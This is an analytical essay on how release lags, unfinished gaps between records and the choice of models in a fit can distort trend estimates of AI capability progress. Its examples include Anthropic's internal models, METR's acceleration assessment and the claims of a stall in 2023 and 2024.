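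On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The decades-old problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. 新智元's *突发！证明黎曼猜想之后，Anthropic未发布AI模型强到令人恐惧* (2026) also credits an unreleased research version of Claude with the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though the article mixes news with a good deal of rumour.

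Results like these are strong evidence of what a model could do by a certain date, because readers can accept a computer-checked proof without trusting a company's benchmark scores. They are much weaker evidence of how far the model is ahead of public ones, because that depends on how public models would do on the same problems.

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's manuscripts how far its unreleased model is ahead of public ones, because that depends on how public models would do on the same problems. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the model solved or made progress on about 9%. Suppose, as an invented example, that the success rate rises with a model's capability score along a logistic S-curve with a slope of 0.2 per point. If the best public model would have managed 5% of the problems, the unreleased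 one is about 3 points ahead. If the public model would have managed only 1%, the lead is more than 11 points.

Public models produce research results too. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, which anyone could use from 9 November, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Some of the 372 problems may have been within reach of models that were already public. A company can also give its own model far more computing time than a customer would pay for, and part of the result then comes from the extra computing time.

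Companies choose which successes to publish, and when. In spring 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved three more problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI #162: Visions of Mythos* noted that Anthropic had so far stayed out of publicity about such results. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview by then, so its silence was not evidence that its models were weaker.

Even a large lead in mathematics may not extend to other work. Proofs are relatively easy to check, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. *My picture of the present in AI* describes models that could often complete tasks that would take an expert months if the results were easy to check, but had improved much less at tasks that were hard to check or conceptually tricky.

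An unreleased model's result in one field can reveal little about how much better the company's next public model will be overall. OpenAI provided an early example in July 2025, when it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, a separate model, came out 19 days later and was only a small step up from o3.

The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts its AECI only 1.5 points above that of Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, and equates this with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 only 50.3%. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, so by this measure Anthropic's public release in June was worse than the model its employees had been using since February.

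Zvi suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic built it for internal work and may not have trained it in the general skills that customers want. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. METR had access to a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

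## What do irregular and chosen release dates do to a fitted trend?

Analysts usually judge whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down by plotting scores against release dates, fitting a straight line to each period and comparing the slopes. Companies choose those dates, so a line can become flatter or steeper without any change in the pace of research.

### How a changing lag bends a straight line

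Suppose that a company's internal frontier rises by r points a month and stands at a + r × s in month s. A model that the company releases in month t, after a lag of d months, has the score that its best model had in month t − d:

score = a + r × (t − d) = (a − r × d) + r × t

If the lag d is the same for every model, it shifts the line d months later. This lowers the line by r × d points but leaves its slope, r, unchanged.

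Now let the lag grow by k months per month, so that d = c + k × t, where c is the lag at the start. The score becomes

score = (a − r × c) + r × (1 − k) × t

and the apparent slope falls from r to r × (1 − k).

For example, the true pace might be 15 points a year while the lag grows from two months to five over a year. The company releases one model on 1 January, two months after finishing it on 1 November. It releases another a year later, five months after finishing it on 1 August. The releases are twelve months apart, but only nine months of research separate the models, so the score rises by 11.25 points instead of 15, which makes progress look a quarter slower than it is. The formula gives the same answer, since k is 3/12 and 15 × (1 − 0.25) = 11.25.

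If the lag then stays at five months, the slope returns to 15, but the line remains 3.75 points lower than it would have been with a two-month lag. Someone who fits separate lines to the two periods will find a slowdown and then a recovery, though neither happened in the research.

A shrinking lag makes progress appear to speed up. If the lag falls from five months to two, fifteen months of research separate two models released a year apart, and the apparent pace is 18.75 points a year instead of 15. This can't go on for long, because a lag can't fall below zero. A company that starts with a five-month lag can gain at most 6.25 points this way, and only once. To double the apparent pace for a whole year, a company would have to cut its lag by twelve months, which is longer than the longest documented wait for any frontier model.

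A growing lag has no such limit, and it can also hide a real acceleration. If research progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year while the lag grows from two months to eight, k is 0.5 and the public still sees 15 points a year. Patel forecasts that companies will hold models back longer as research speeds up, which would produce this combination.

Even a constant lag between finishing a model and releasing it makes an acceleration visible later. Suppose the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year on 1 January, and the company releases a model every four months, each two months after finishing it. The January release is on the old trend line because the company finished it in November. The May release is 2.5 points above the line, which is not much more than the error in a top model's score. The change becomes hard to miss only with the September release, which is 7.5 points above the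 line and comes eight months after the pace doubled.

Lags that vary at random, without growing or shrinking on average, flatten the line a little. A model with an unusually long lag appears too far to the right on the chart, and one with an unusually short lag too far to the left. This spreads the dates out while the scores stay the same. If the lags are unrelated to the dates on which the company finished its models, the expected slope for a large number of models is

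r × V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of the finishing dates and W the variance of the lags. For models finished evenly over one year, V is 12 square months. A standard deviation of one month in the lags then reduces a pace of 15 points a year to 13.8. Over three years, V is nine times as large and the loss is less than 1%, so irregular lags mainly affect short trends.

### The unfinished last gap

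Most record series end with a flat stretch, because the next record hasn't arrived yet. That stretch is only a lower bound on the gap between the last record and the next. Statisticians call such data right-censored. Survival times in medical trials are censored in the same way for patients who are still alive when the trial ends.

On 13 August 2026, the ECI record had stood for 65 days. The next model known to beat it, Claude Fable 5.1, has a system card dated 1 September, which makes the completed gap about 84 days. Anyone comparing this gap with earlier, completed ones on 13 August would have counted only its first 65 days.

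Leaving out the last gap is also a mistake. The twelve completed gaps since o1-mini lasted 635 days in total, or 53 days on average. Counting the unfinished gap as if it had ended on 13 August raises the average to 54 days. If records arrive at random times, the best estimate is the total time observed, 700 days, divided by the twelve records, which gives 58 days.

The flat end also affects comparisons with a trend line. On 13 August, the record was 2 points below Epoch AI's line, but the line had risen 2.5 points since June, so a record that started exactly on it would have been even further below. It is fairer to compare each model with the line on its release date.

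The opposite error occurs on release days, when people are most likely to redo their charts. A series that ends on the day of a new record stops at its highest point relative to the trend and leaves out the flat days that follow.

### Which models belong in the fit?

An analyst can fit a trend line to only the record-setting models, to all models, or to the current record, counted once every month. These choices give different slopes, as a small invented dataset shows. Suppose the score of a company's best internal model starts at 100 and rises by exactly one point a month. The company releases its best model in months 0, 4 and 8, and then not again until month 16. In between, it releases smaller models that score seven points less than its best internal model at the time.

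| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Large | 100 |
| 2 | Small | 95 |
| 4 | Large | 104 |
| 6 | Small | 99 |
| 8 | Large | 108 |
| 10 | Small | 103 |
| 14 | Small | 107 |
| 16 | Large | 116 |

The true pace is 12 points a year throughout. The next table gives the least-squares slopes in month 15, just before the large release, and in month 16, just after it. The last column assumes instead that research stopped in month 9, so the new large model scores only 109.

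| Points in the fit | Month 15 | Month 16, score 116 | Month 16, score 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.6 |
| All models | 7.9 | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| Record repeated monthly | 7.9 | 9.2 | 7.5 |

In month 15, two of the three methods underestimate the rate of progress by a third. The slope fitted to all models is too low because the latest points are small models, and the slope fitted to the repeated record is too low because it includes the score of 108 eight times. One release then raises the first slope by more than 40% and the second by 16%, although the pace of research stays the same.

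Fitting a trend to only the record-setting models gives the right answer both times, but only because research happened to continue. The slope in month 15 would have been 12 even if research had stopped in month 9, since this method has no data between records. The slope falls to 6.6 on the day the weak model is released.

Repeating the record also makes the estimate look more certain than it is. By month 16 the series has 17 values, but they come from only four models. Software that treats them as 17 separate measurements will report too small a margin of error.

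In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested how much such choices matter for real data by preparing each of four capability measures in four ways. The first used only models that set a record on release, and the second used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third gave each day the record that stood at the time. The fourth drew straight lines between consecutive records and used them to give each day a value.

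The fourth method deals with a problem that more frequent releases cause. When each record is carried forward until the next one, its average lag behind the internal frontier includes half the interval between releases. If a company moves from a release every four months to one every month, that half-interval shrinks by a month and a half, which raises the average record by 1.9 points at a pace of 15 points a year. The slope increases during the change even though research is no faster. Drawing straight lines between the records avoids most of this effect. In the invented dataset, these lines give 12 points a year both before and after the strong release.

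Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four methods. Progress had sped up on the ECI, on METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics tests, but not on an index built from WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted later models' results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the three measures where progress had sped up, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a single growth rate from the data.

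This is good evidence that the 2024 speed-up did not depend on which points Epoch AI chose. It is weaker evidence that changes in release lag played no part, because all four methods use release dates. If companies had steadily shortened their lags, all four would have shown some of the same false acceleration.

### One late point: Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a single new model can change an estimate of acceleration. Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date when the slope may change, and dividing the second slope by the first. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the fit uses Anthropic's AECI scores, which cover about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic published results for several breakpoints.

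| Breakpoint | Slope before, points a year | Slope after, points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Moving the breakpoint by 73 days more than doubled the estimated speed-up. The reason is that Mythos Preview was the only later record-setting model in the second fit. If a single late model is e points above the old line and g years after the breakpoint, the new slope is

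old slope + e / g

The excess e depends on the model, but the analyst chooses g. As the breakpoint moves closer to the model, g approaches zero and the slope grows without limit.

Figures from Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.7 put the old slope at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line. Mythos Preview was announced 61 days (0.167 years) after Opus 4.6, so the slope after a breakpoint at Opus 4.6 is 13.6 + 5.8/0.167, or about 48 points a year, which is 3.6 times the old slope. With a breakpoint at Opus 4.5, 134 days before the announcement, the same formula gives 2.2 times. The line after the breakpoint then also has to fit Opus 4.6, and if that model was exactly on the old line, the estimate falls to 1.9, close to Anthropic's 1.86.

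The result depends just as much on the date of Mythos Preview. The next table shows the result for three possible dates, with the same score and the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. It assumes that Anthropic measured the 5.8 points on the day of the announcement.

| Date for Mythos Preview | Points above the old line | Slope after Opus 4.6, points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, wide use by employees | 7.4 | 155 | 11.4 times |
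| 7 April, announcement | 5.8 | 48 | 3.6 times |
| 9 June, comparable public model | 3.5 | 24 | 1.7 times |

None of these is a good estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. A large model finished after a long training run can advance the internal frontier by several months' worth of progress in one day. Dividing that jump by the few weeks since the last model treats a one-time gain as a new permanent pace.

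Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and scored only about 1 point above the old line, within the margin of error. If everything at Anthropic had started improving three or four times as fast in February, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the line too. Adding it to the single-breakpoint calculation lowers the estimated rate of improvement after Opus 4.6 from 3.6 times the old rate to 2.3 times.

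Anthropic's method fits the trend only to record-setting models, so it leaves out Opus 4.7, which scored lower than Mythos Preview. This is a weakness of such fits, because they drop a model that is evidence against an acceleration just because it came out soon after a much stronger one.

Opus 4.7's score doesn't rule out every kind of acceleration, though. Employees had been using Mythos Preview widely for only 51 days when Opus 4.7 came out, so they had little time to use it in building Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also belonged to a less capable model class. Its score is therefore better evidence against a general speed-up before Mythos Preview than against one that Mythos Preview might have caused later.

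Todd examined the evidence a few weeks after the announcement in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months. An outside conversion to the public ECI gave it a score of about 161, roughly on the industry's trend, though that score may be slightly too high. Both figures came from Anthropic's data, so they mainly show that a large jump for Anthropic could be a normal step for the industry.

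Todd considered four explanations. First, the score could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals. Second, the company could have increased training compute by an unusual amount, which it couldn't repeat at the same rate. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Third, AI systems could have been learning general skills that help with long tasks of every kind. Fourth, AI could have been making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the first two explanations most plausible and estimated from other people's work that AI was then speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

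### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Far better evidence was available by the autumn. At Anthropic's invitation, METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. The team was equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to models.

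Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline METR's requests for data, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR's conclusions therefore rest on scores that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Outsiders can check the arithmetic on the published scores, but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

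METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers random error within one method of analysis. When METR changed the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Lorica reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

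If the old pace was 15 points a year, 1.1 times that would be 16.5 points and 2.9 times would be 43.5. The low end is so close to no acceleration that the difference would hardly show on a chart of a year's releases. Someone who reads only the 95% interval would think the data had ruled this out.

METR also made a broader judgement that drew on the redacted evidence. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.

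METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. It thought factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. METR had no decisive evidence for the AI share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some employees put their speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

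EconoTimes lists three reasons METR gave for caution. AECI tests may not reflect progress on broader, less clearly defined work. Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to the benchmarks, which would inflate recent scores. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was also comparatively slow, which makes the later pace look faster.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it speeds up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines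 Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure and moves its forecasts for automated AI research earlier because of it. The published scores can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the 95% interval for the total acceleration alone runs from well below two to well above it.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI's effect on its research was significant but less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report called it plausible that the overall factor already exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Part of the apparent jump between August and November therefore came from a change in what outsiders were told.

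### Adding internal models to the public ones

METR's chart includes several unreleased Anthropic models. According to Brinsa, METR dated each one by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. These extra points help distinguish a permanent change of pace from a single jump.

Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year. If there was a single jump at Mythos Preview, every later model would be about 5.8 points above the old line, with progress continuing at 15 points a year. If the pace instead rose to 29 points a year in October 2025, models would be 7 points above the old line in April 2026 and 14 points above it in October 2026. The two explanations differ by about 1 point in April, which is less than the error in a score, and by 8 points in October. Evidence from the months after Mythos Preview would therefore distinguish them much better than a more precise measurement of Mythos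 Preview itself, and Anthropic's employees had newer models during those months than the public did.

With METR's internal scores included, the data no longer fit a single jump with no change of pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same point (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Mowshowitz thinks a single jump is a defensible reading of the public models alone, though he always doubted it. He notes that the newer models, including unreleased ones, raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times.

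A jump can also occur together with a smaller change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well. The figure was 1.69 times when the faster slope started ten weeks after employees got an early version of Mythos Preview, which allowed time for the model to affect research. These are rough fits to a few points, and dprkay warns that the error bars are large enough that the pattern could be noise. Still, they show that the internal models can rule out a jump alone while leaving room for a true acceleration somewhat below 1.9 times.

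The dates of the internal models may account for a small part of the difference. If a chart dates older models by public release and the newest ones by internal use, the lag falls to zero partway through the series. Suppose the true pace is a steady 15 points a year and a two-month lag disappears during the final year. Fourteen months of research then appear in twelve, so progress looks 1.17 times as fast. That is far too small to explain the 1.9 figure, but it is larger than the lowest of METR's alternative estimates.

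Scores from after METR's assessment suggest that the pace really changed. In Kaplan's data, scores rose by 9.5 points across the three public Fable models between 9 June and 9 November, or 23 points a year. A single jump followed by the old pace would have produced a rise of 6.3 points. If each score has an error of about 2 points, as top models' scores do on the ECI, the difference of 3.2 points is only slightly larger than the error. The internal models' scores rose faster, by 10.5 points in at most four months between the August and November models, or at least 32 points a year. At the old pace, they would have risen by at most 5 points.

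Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both are well informed about AI companies, so their surprise suggests that public releases were a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

### One company or the whole industry

The estimate is lower, at 1.4, with other developers included, but one company can speed up more than the industry's frontier does. Suppose that a leading company improves by 15 points a year, and a second company, 8 points behind, speeds up from 15 points a year to 29. The second company takes the lead after about seven months. By the end of the year it has gained 29 points, but the best score across both companies has risen by only 21, because the second company's first 8 points just brought it to the leader's starting score. The second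 company has sped up 1.9 times and the frontier 1.4 times.

The gap in this example is probably too large for Anthropic. On the public ECI, Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind the record when it came out in November 2025. With a 3-point gap, the frontier would speed up by about 1.7 times, so catching up would explain only part of the drop from 1.9 to 1.4.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that the whole acceleration may have been a delayed version of an earlier one. The industry's frontier started rising about twice as fast in 2024, but this was mainly OpenAI's doing, after it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change then. Their own pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in the public ECI without any internal models. Each company sped up once, so the frontier never became four times as fast as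 the original trend. On this view, Anthropic's change of pace could reflect its own late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and AI's help with research would not be needed to explain it.

This explanation fits METR's view that factors unrelated to AI contributed in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI accounts for most of the acceleration in October 2026, but the reasons for that judgement are redacted. The public ECI alone isn't enough to tell the two causes apart, because either would make Anthropic's line steeper.

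Up to August 2026 there was little sign that the industry's frontier had also sped up. Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on the trend of 14 points a year when it came out in June. Since then the best public score has risen from 162.5 to 173 in at most six months, or about 21 points a year, and it is now about 4 points above the old trend line. Errors of 2 points at each end could account for much of that excess.

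## Did earlier claims of a stall rest on gaps between releases?

Commentators announced a slowdown in AI several times before 2026, and enough time has passed to check two of these episodes. The year after GPT-4's release in March 2023 contains the longest flat stretch in the ECI record. In November and December 2024, reports about a disappointing unreleased model at OpenAI prompted more articles about AI reaching a limit.

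### The year after GPT-4

GPT-4 kept the record for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. The stretch looks longer if we allow for the margin of error. The first record holder to score above the top of GPT-4's 90% range, 130.1, was o1-mini, 548 days after GPT-4.

Time horizons rose more, from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months later, according to METR figures that Epoch AI republished. That is one doubling every 258 days, which is slower than METR's average of about 196 days since 2019 but far from a stall.

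Epoch AI notes that many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o instead. In *GPT-4o hot take*, Marcus argued directly from the gap between releases, treating each day without a GPT-5-level model from OpenAI or any competitor as evidence that AI may have reached diminishing returns.

The argument is valid, but the wait was weak evidence. GPT-4o came out 426 days after GPT-4, while OpenAI had taken 469 days to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 1,020 days from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Suppose that new generations arrive at random times, 1,020 days apart on average. Even with steady progress, the chance of seeing none for 426 days is

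e^(−426/1020) = 66%

The chance of a wait this long is 100% if progress has ended and 66% if it has continued. The wait should therefore have multiplied the odds of a stall by 1/0.66, or about 1.5. If the average interval between releases is instead taken to be 469 days, the factor is 2.5. Someone who first thought a stall 20% likely should have raised that estimate to between 28% and 38%.

Meanwhile, companies were improving their models in ways that capability scores don't measure. In July 2024, Willison (2024) relayed Drew Breunig's observation that the best models were converging on GPT-4's level and competing on speed and price. Willison thought it was hard to tell whether the next generation would be much better, because anyone who knew probably worked for a company whose valuation depended on the answer.

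### A head start or a slowdown?

OpenAI's competitors were well behind when GPT-4 came out, so they had to catch up before they could set a record. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from September 2026.

| Company | First model to reach GPT-4's score | Release date | Days after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 14 May 2024 | 427 |
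| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | 497 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 498 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 555 |

Just before GPT-4, the best competing model in the data was Meta's LLaMA-65B, with a score of 109.7. Over about a year, the competitors' best public score rose by 17 points, reached with Claude 3 Opus, while the overall record hardly moved. Some of that rise came from the timing of releases, because Google had built PaLM by April 2022 but had not released it. PaLM scores 114.6 in Epoch AI's older table. From PaLM to Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI's competitors gained 12 points in 23 months, or about 6 a year. They also knew from GPT-4 what was possible, so their gains don't show that the best models overall were still improving.

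Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models can roughly separate the effect of OpenAI's head start from a slowdown across the field. GPT-4 was 3.2 points above the line on its release date, and the line didn't reach GPT-4's score until about 11 September 2023. The record would therefore have stayed flat for those six months even if the field had progressed steadily. By 29 February 2024 the line had risen further, and Claude 3 Opus was 2.7 points below it.

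So OpenAI's head start accounts for about half of the 352 days, and in the other half the whole field fell behind the trend. This split is approximate because GPT-4's score could be off by 4 or 5 points, and because the trend line isn't an independent forecast. Epoch AI fitted it to GPT-4 and nine later models.

Unreleased models could in principle explain the second half. How long a record stands in public depends on the release lags at both ends:

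public gap = internal gap + lag of the new record holder − lag of the old one

OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run about seven months before releasing the model. Unless Anthropic held Claude 3 Opus back for even longer, release lags made the public gap shorter than the internal one. With a two-month lag for Opus, the internal gap would have been about 500 days. (The true figure is probably lower, since GPT-4 was not yet usable when its main run ended.)

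The calculation would be wrong if OpenAI had built a clearly better model in 2023 and kept it private. Its Q* project, the forerunner of o1, existed by that November, but nobody has published results showing how good the project's models were then.

### What OpenAI's pretraining record adds

Better evidence on OpenAI's research in those years appeared in November 2026, when the company's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over every token in a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.904), or about 40%.

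*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. At GPT-4o's level, that raises the typical probability a model gives the correct next token by less than one percentage point a year. From February 2026, the loss fell about seven times as fast.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except in the larger GPT-4.5. This is evidence that pretraining progress did slow in the year after GPT-4. It also makes it less likely that OpenAI was hiding a much better base model (a model before post-training), although the published list may not include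 every model the company trained.

The measurements are limited because OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own code and changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the losses could understate the improvement. Raschka rejects the word "plateau" and argues that pretraining kept improving but got less attention than reinforcement learning. A slowly falling loss is consistent with either description.

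The slowdown may have come from a gap between training runs. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, applied two years' worth of research at once. If so, OpenAI's knowledge of how to train models improved more steadily than its models did. Even its best internal models would not have benefited from better pretraining during those two years, because the research had not yet been applied to them.

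### Orion and the reports of late 2024

On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly. The public record was not unusually flat at the time, since o1-mini had raised it by 6.6 points only 58 days earlier. The report relied on people who knew about Orion, a model that OpenAI had not yet released and later called GPT-4.5.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) reports that employees who tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but the improvement was smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and it might not be reliably better at programming. OpenAI had created a team to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds that Orion had already matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, so the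 rest of training improved it less than the company had hoped.

Other writers turned this into a claim about the whole field. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* described a slowdown across the industry. On 26 November, *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) described mounting evidence that exponential growth in AI might be ending. Besides Orion, these writers could point to press reports of similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's suggestion that simply making models larger no longer brought proportional gains.

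Marketing AI Institute quotes Dan Shipper, co-founder of the media company Every, as saying at the time that The Information's headline was technically correct, but that he was hearing the opposite of a slowdown from people at the labs.

Public models without reasoning were also improving quickly. The best ECI score among them rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 134.3 in October, when Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is about 13 points a year, twice the long-run rate for such models, though errors of several points in the scores make the exact pace uncertain. OpenAI's GPT series barely improved, with GPT-4o gaining only 0.6 points between May and November. People who mainly followed OpenAI's GPT models therefore had more reason to see a stall than those who compared companies.

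OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, but the public could not use it until April. Lovely (2025) reports in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to about 72%, up from 4.4% a year earlier. François Chollet, who co-created the ARC-AGI puzzles and whom some consider sceptical of scaling, called the model a "genuine breakthrough".

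### Was Orion really a disappointment?

The later scores support the employees' description of Orion. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher than GPT-4, about half the gain from InstructGPT to GPT-4. An earlier release would not have made that gain larger. If OpenAI had released Orion on the day of The Information's report, with its February score, the model would have beaten o1-mini by 1 point and held the record for 38 days, until o1 came out.

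The GPT-4.5 training run did reach about the same pretraining loss as GPT-5.5, which came out fourteen months later. But GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher on the ECI, so low pretraining loss alone was not enough to produce a model that capable.

Reinforcement learning also accounted for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). So OpenAI resumed fast progress by another method while gains from pretraining were disappointing. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found a smaller effect among models with downloadable weights. With pretraining quality held constant, their scores rose about half as fast as the best scores in that group, so pretraining still mattered a good deal outside OpenAI.

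Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, so someone whose work was hard to check could reasonably have noticed less progress in 2024 than the ECI suggests.

OpenAI's GPT models progressed slowly partly because the company chose to put other models first, which delayed the next GPT model. The Information recalled that Sam Altman, when asked about OpenAI's plans, had said the company was prioritizing o1 and its successors and that limited computing resources made it hard to launch many things in parallel.

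According to a forum comment that appears with a post from The Obsolete Newsletter, pretraining could also look finished when it wasn't because companies need one to two years to turn a decision to build a larger computing system into a better model. The comment, written after o3's announcement, predicted that systems of about 1 gigawatt would be built by the end of 2025 and used to train models in 2026. Models at the time were trained on 50-megawatt systems. OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall faster in February 2026, but the published losses don't show how much of the change came from larger systems.

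### Lovely's change of mind

In June 2024, Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint and wrote, "We haven't seen anything more than marginal improvements in the year+ since GPT-4." In January 2025, Lovely quoted that sentence in The Obsolete Newsletter and said it now seemed wrong. Lovely thought that progress was continuing and perhaps accelerating, mainly because of reasoning models.

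The ECI rose by just 3.8 points between GPT-4 and the end of June 2024, which supports much of the original description. The forecast was also partly right, since GPT-4.5 disappointed. The mistake was assuming that the next large GPT model would determine how fast AI improved.

Lovely had already drafted the TIME essay when OpenAI announced o3, so the change of mind did not depend on that model. Much of the evidence was public by then, including o1's results on difficult science questions. Lovely thought progress looked stalled because most people don't do graduate-level science and so didn't notice these gains. This is different from a release gap, because anyone who paid for ChatGPT could try o1-preview in September.

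Lovely also conceded that the hidden improvements of 2024 might not match the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This was too cautious by the ECI, on which the record score rose by 16.5 points in 2024, more than twice the 7-point gap between those two models. Yet The Obsolete Newsletter reports that the day after o3's announcement, *The New York Times*, *WIRED*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg all carried headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing.

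### Scoring the flat stretches and the claims

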